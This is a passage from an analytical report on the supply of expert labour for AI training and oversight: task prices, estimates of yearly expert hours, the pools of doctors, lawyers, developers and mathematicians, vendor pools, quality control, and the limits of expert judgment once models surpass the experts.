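| 10 hours | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 hours | 23 | 42 | 132 |
| 1,000 hours | 42 | 132 | 1,320 |

At $138 an hour, a 1,000-hour task would cost about $5,800 if β is 0.25 and $182,000 if β is 1. Labs already pay $5,800 for some tasks, but $182,000 is nine times the $20,000 price that Barber and Denain's interviewees call rare.

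Mercor's prices give weak evidence about the exponent. Foody's highest price, $10,000, is five times the $2,000 in his example. If the highest price is for one of Mercor's month-long tasks, at 167 hours, and the example is for a five-hour task, then a task 33 times as long has five times the price. That implies an exponent of about 0.46, close to the middle case. But Foody didn't link prices to lengths this way, and price also depends on the expert's field and on what the customer will pay.

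### Published estimates

No one appears to have published an estimate of the total expert hours that AI oversight takes. The closest estimates are of other kinds of human work.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate the cost of paying people to write a model's entire training text from scratch. They assume that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even at that wage, for the 64 models they study, writing the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They value several recent datasets at more than $10 billion each. At $3.85 an hour, that is at least 2.6 billion hours per dataset, or 36 to 51 times the industry's yearly expert hours. Those hours are the work of everyone who wrote the books and web pages, most of whom never worked for an AI company.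 The estimate is therefore relevant to what labs might owe authors, but not to how many experts they need to hire.

AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers by March 2027. According to *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, it assumes that labs pay 20,000 people to record themselves doing long projects. At 2,000 hours a year each, they would record 40 million hours a year, nearly as much as the lower estimate from spending, but that would cover only 40,000 projects of 1,000 hours each. The post argues that this could be more than enough or far too little, because nobody knows how many examples a model needs or whether recordings from mediocre companies would be good enough.

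Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come closest to estimating the total time for training tasks in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 math problems. If a person needs five minutes per problem, the whole set would take about six years of nonstop work. A training run with 1,000 times as much RL compute would need tasks that take a person about 6,000 years, assuming the same number of attempts per task. They round this up to 10,000 years because nobody knows how future runs will differ.

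The training tasks represent 10,000 years of nonstop work, or about 88 million hours. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the work of making Windows Server 2008 or Grand Theft Auto V, each of which they put at around 10,000 years. If those are ordinary work-years of 2,000 hours, the training tasks represent more than four times as much work as either project.

The 88 million hours are the time people would take to do the tasks, so converting them into expert hours requires an estimate of how long each task takes to write. If every task lasts ten hours and takes ten hours to write, the run needs 8.8 million tasks and 88 million hours of writing, more than the industry's current yearly total. With 100-hour tasks and a β of 0.5, it needs 880,000 tasks that take 32 hours each to write, or 28 million hours. For a fixed amount of practice, longer tasks reduce the total writing time as long as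 β is below 1.

Barnett and colleagues hope to avoid most of this work by having models copy existing software. The original program serves as the answer key, so no expert has to write one. They concede that thorough tests would still take substantial engineering effort. The method also offers little help with tasks such as writing a legal memo or making a medical diagnosis, because there is no program to copy.

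## Whether enough qualified experts exist

In most fields, labs need only a tiny share of the qualified people. Labs and vendors probably pay for 50 million to 70 million expert hours each year, which is the work of 25,000 to 36,000 full-time people. The US alone has over 800,000 jobs for doctors. But most professionals already have a job, and a lab that needs a pediatric surgeon can't use a tax lawyer instead. Some narrow fields already have too few experts.

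### Large professions

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* lists 839,000 jobs in 2024, its *Lawyers* lists 864,800 in the same year, and its *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists 1,905,400 in 2025. For researchers, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. doctorate awards* reports 58,131 new doctorates in 2024 and average growth of 3% a year since 1958. Steady growth at that rate would mean about 1.3 million doctorates awarded over the 35 years to 2024.

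The hours these people could offer are:

hours a year = people × share qualified × share willing and free × hours a week × 48 weeks

The shares and weekly hours in the table are guesses. The last column shows what share of qualified people would have to take part if labs needed 6 million hours a year from the field, which is a tenth of current demand.

| Field | People or jobs | Qualified | Willing and free | Hours a week | Hours on offer a year | Share needed for 6 million hours |
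|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 839,000 | 80% | 2% | 4 | 2.6 million | 4.7% |
| Lawyers | 864,800 | 70% | 4% | 6 | 7.0 million | 3.4% |
| Software developers and testers | 1,905,400 | 50% | 5% | 8 | 18.3 million | 1.6% |
| Research doctorates since 1990 | 1.3 million | 50% | 5% | 6 | 9.4 million | 3.2% |

The four groups together offer about 37 million hours, more than half of what the industry now buys. Some people are counted twice because many developers have doctorates, but the table also leaves out accountants, teachers, most engineers and everyone outside the US. A general shortage of experts is therefore unlikely at today's demand.

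Of the four fields, medicine has the tightest supply of experts. Becker's reports that the US will be short more than 141,000 physicians by 2038, so doctors who want extra hours can usually find them in a clinic. Supplying 6 million hours would take the equivalent of 3,000 full-time doctors, or about 2% of the projected shortage, but labs would still have to recruit more than twice as many doctors as assumed in the table.

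Law has more qualified people than the job count suggests. LawFuel reports that the number of active lawyers grew by 73,363, or 5.6%, in a decade. This implies a total of about 1.4 million, roughly half a million more than the number of lawyers' jobs. Some of these additional lawyers work in business or government under other titles, and some may be semi-retired and glad to do a few hours of review work a week.

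### From 839,000 doctors to 40 mathematicians

On the table's assumptions, about 13,400 US doctors would each work 192 hours a year. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, needed only 262 physicians from around the world, so a lab could easily staff a project like that. It would struggle if the work required a rare specialty. The US has 28,200 jobs for radiologists, 8,300 for neurologists and 1,100 for pediatric surgeons. At the same rates, 18 pediatric surgeons would take part and work a total of 3,400 hours a year. If three of them judged each output and each judgment took 1.8 hours, the time a first grading took in GDPval, they could cover about 630 outputs a year.

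Research mathematics has even smaller fields. Suppose 40 people in the world can referee a new result in some subfield. If a quarter of them are willing and free for three hours a week, they offer 1,440 hours a year. If a long proof needs two referees for 100 hours each, the subfield can check about seven a year. If a lab pays enough to recruit half of the 40, they can check 14. Even if all 40 agree, the limit is 28, and refereeing for labs would take time they now spend on journals or their own research.

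OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on one day in October 2026. If each paper had needed that much checking and the papers had been spread evenly over 100 subfields of this size, they would have used up a year of each subfield's refereeing capacity. Formal proofs reduce the checking that referees must do, but papers without them still need a referee from the right subfield.

### What the vendors' pools contain

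Sacra puts Mercor's pool at over 300,000 professionals. Mercor has hired more than 100,000 contractors to date, and a little over 30,000, about a tenth of the pool, are active in a typical week. Spread evenly over the 923 US occupations in Mercor's benchmark map, the pool would have 325 people per occupation, about 33 of them active. Labs often need specialists within an occupation. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) lists recent Mercor postings for a physicist who specializes in general relativity and a physician with primary care experience in Rwanda.

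Other vendors' pools look even larger. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, according to Dzieza. Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese article about the recruiting site Handshake, reports that the site can draw on 30 million users. Most joined to look for a job, many as students. When a lab's model fails at a task in oil and gas, Handshake still has to find people who have done that particular work.

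Adding the pools would count many people several times, because workers sign up with other vendors while they wait for a project. Vendors have little reason to limit registrations, since contractors who aren't working cost them nothing. A large surplus helps vendors, as people who fear missing out start new tasks within minutes. Some registrants also lack the qualifications they claim.

A better measure of supply would be how many people in a given specialty accept an offer within a week and then pass a quality check. Vendors must know this number, but they don't appear to publish it.

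### Scarce experts or scarce quality control

A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that the hard part is managing them and controlling quality. Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm, says that the need for thousands of domain experts is a fundamental bottleneck for labs and that traditional recruiters take months to find specialists. If experts are scarce, pay should be high and rising, projects should fill slowly, and few qualified people should be idle.

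Pay data support both views, depending on the field. The best-paying platforms' median rates are up to 1.6 times what a typical US doctor earns per hour, 1.7 times what a software developer earns and 1.9 times what a lawyer earns. Much of that premium compensates for insecure work, since contractors get no benefits or guaranteed hours. Rates for generalists have fallen, but even the best typical rate can be too low to attract scarce specialists. US cardiologists average $432,490 a year, or about $208 an hour for a 40-hour week, so they would take a pay cut to work at the highest platform median for medicine, which is $180 an hour.

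General projects fill quickly. Katya, the former journalist in Dzieza's article, got an offer on a Sunday evening for a project whose training call began 45 minutes later. Workers on that project dropped everything to claim new tasks before they ran out. Sacra reports that single projects can grow to more than 5,000 contractors. The time it takes to find three relativity specialists would be a much better test of the scarcity view, but there are no comparable figures for it.

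Many workers are idle. A screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. A worker interviewed by AlgorithmWatch spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. Futurism cites a study in which about 86% of data workers struggled to pay their bills last year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance, though data workers are a broader group than experts.

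But idle workers in one field are weak evidence of a surplus in another. The linguist who could no longer stump the models told Dzieza he had been without work for five months. When he looked for new projects, he found only requests for medical experts, human resources managers and teachers. A lab may also start a project with chemists and then decide it wants only organic chemists. Sudden changes like these can create a surplus in one specialty and a shortage in another at the same time.

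The founder's view therefore fits most of the current market, while the scarcity view fits narrow specialties and part of medicine. People who can run the projects are also in short supply. A researcher at a smaller lab told Barber and Denain that it isn't easy to find people to oversee building environments. The job requires someone who knows the profession and how current models fail, and who can tell whether contractors are doing honest work. Many of Mercor's project managers are in their 20s, and lawyers and scientists complained to Dzieza that the managers gave contradictory instructions.

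Better management could add more usable hours than recruiting would. If labs pay for 60 million hours, raising the usable share from 70% to 90% would increase usable hours from 42 million to 54 million. The extra 12 million hours are more than all the doctors and lawyers in the earlier table would offer.

### What changes the supply

Higher pay attracts people who have other options, so it matters most for doctors and senior lawyers. It works less well if the job is unpleasant. *Human Resources Director* reported that Amanda Brown, a biology professor who took projects through Mercor and Handshake, found the pay appealing at first, but then the hours increased sharply and the deadlines tightened.

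Weak hiring elsewhere has probably drawn more experts to this work than pay has. Dzieza reports that, apart from the 2008 crash and the pandemic, hiring is at its lowest in decades. In August 2025, Handshake had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each received 26% more applications. NCSES reports that the share of new doctorate recipients with a definite job also fell in every broad field of science and engineering between 2023 and 2024, by six percentage points in mathematics and statistics. Futurism describes an Ivy League PhD who lived on food stamps before applying for a $55-an-hour Mercor job.

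Labs could lose these people if hiring recovers. A weak job market also helps labs less in fields that are still growing, such as legal services. That field employed 21,700 more people in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to FindLaw.

Employers' rules keep many of the people with the most current knowledge out of oversight work. Banks and law firms can forbid outside work, and few would let employees describe how they handle deals. Vendors can hire former employees, but their knowledge goes out of date, and lawyers must still protect clients' secrets after leaving a firm. Doctors have similar duties to patients. An expert can change the names and facts in a real case, but this takes time and may remove the details that made the case hard.

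Some experts also don't want to train their replacements. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. Her corrections became unnecessary within about a week, *Human Resources Director* reports, and she later left the industry for a sales job. A documentary-maker compared the work to digging his own grave, according to a screenwriter Dzieza interviewed. But the screenwriter and many of her colleagues kept working because they needed the money. Senior experts with secure jobs are probably more likely to refuse, because they can afford to.

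Recruiting abroad would multiply the supply of experts in fields where the knowledge is the same everywhere, such as mathematics or chemistry. It would help less in law, since a Kenyan lawyer may know little about Delaware contract law. Mercor has opened offices in London and New York, partly to recruit, Foody writes. But expansion also brings new customers who need the same experts. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an Asian office next year and hopes to win clients there, including Chinese model developers. Each new country or language can also require experts from its own small pool. A model that serves patients in Rwanda, for example, needs doctors who know Rwandan clinics.

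### How long it takes to train more experts

The supply of experts grows far more slowly than the number of AI tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of jobs to rise by 3% for doctors and 4% for lawyers between 2024 and 2034, and by 10% for software developers and testers between 2025 and 2035. A US doctor needs four years of medical school and three to nine years of residency, so a student who starts in 2027 will finish between 2034 and 2040. NCSES's *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients* gives a median of six years from the start of graduate school to a doctorate. About half of the 2024 recipients held temporary visas, so immigration rules also affect how many stay in the US.

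Slow growth in the number of experts wouldn't prevent labs from finding enough people for the middle projection for 2030, which is 62,000 full-time workers across all fields. The high projection is 1.3 million, one and a half times the number of doctors' jobs in the US. Even if labs could afford that many workers, they would have to take them from other work.

The supply of qualified experts in the most advanced fields may hardly be growing. According to NCSES, 260 new mathematics and statistics doctorate recipients with jobs lined up were going into academic jobs in 2024, compared with 256 in 2004, while the number going into other jobs rose from 94 to 415. Those counts leave out postdoctoral research posts, where many future professors start. If universities remain the main place where people learn to referee new mathematics, the supply of referees will grow more slowly than the number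 of mathematicians.

AI could also shrink the future supply of experts by removing junior jobs. Experts learn much of their judgment by doing simple work under supervision, and models can now do a lot of that work. International Business Times' *AI Is Creating More Jobs For Experienced Workers* (2026) describes a widening gap between experienced workers and people starting their careers. The evidence from law is mixed. FindLaw reports that fewer graduates of the class of 2025 got jobs at firms with over 500 lawyers, but LawFuel describes a recent entry-level market as the strongest in years.

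The effect of fewer junior jobs would be easy to miss at first. If a profession hired 20% fewer beginners for ten years, and careers lasted 35 years, the total number of professionals would fall by only about 6%, but there would be 20% fewer people with under ten years' experience. The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks had 14 years' experience on average, so labs would notice the gap mostly in the following decade, when the missing people could not be trained quickly.

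Experienced people can lose skill too. A programmer who lets a model write and debug everything gets less practice at finding mistakes without it. The developers who turned down METR's second trial rather than work without AI showed that they depended on it, not that they had lost skill, but people who never work unaided are likely to get worse at it. Labs could have their reviewers do some work without AI, as airlines have pilots practice flying by hand, but they would have to pay for time spent only on practice.

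### When models know more than the experts

More money can recruit more specialists, but it can't make them right about questions that are beyond them. Suppose several experts each choose between two answers and the lab follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right depends on how often each expert is right:

| Experts | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 50% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
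|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

If each expert is right 60% of the time, a lab can improve accuracy by hiring more of them. At 50%, hiring more doesn't help, and below 50% it makes the result worse. Experts can fall below 50% when the wrong answer fits what their field believes and the right one doesn't. For example, a doctor may reject a correct but unfamiliar diagnosis for a familiar one, and a hundred doctors with the same training may make the same mistake.

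Experts can still give reliable judgments if checking work is easier than doing it. A mathematician who could never have proved the Riemann hypothesis can confirm that the formal statement is right and let Lean check a model's proof. A chemist can run a reaction that a model designed, even without understanding why the model chose it. Labs would then pay experts to design and run tests rather than to say which answer looks better.

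In fields such as business strategy, where tests like these are slow or impossible, experts can still catch factual mistakes and obvious gaps, but they can't reliably tell an excellent plan from one that only looks excellent.

Even writing training tasks becomes harder. When a model fails every attempt at a task, a lab can normally have a second expert solve it to show that it is possible. Once no specialist can solve it, the lab can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible unless a model eventually solves it and the lab can confirm the solution without relying on an expert's opinion.
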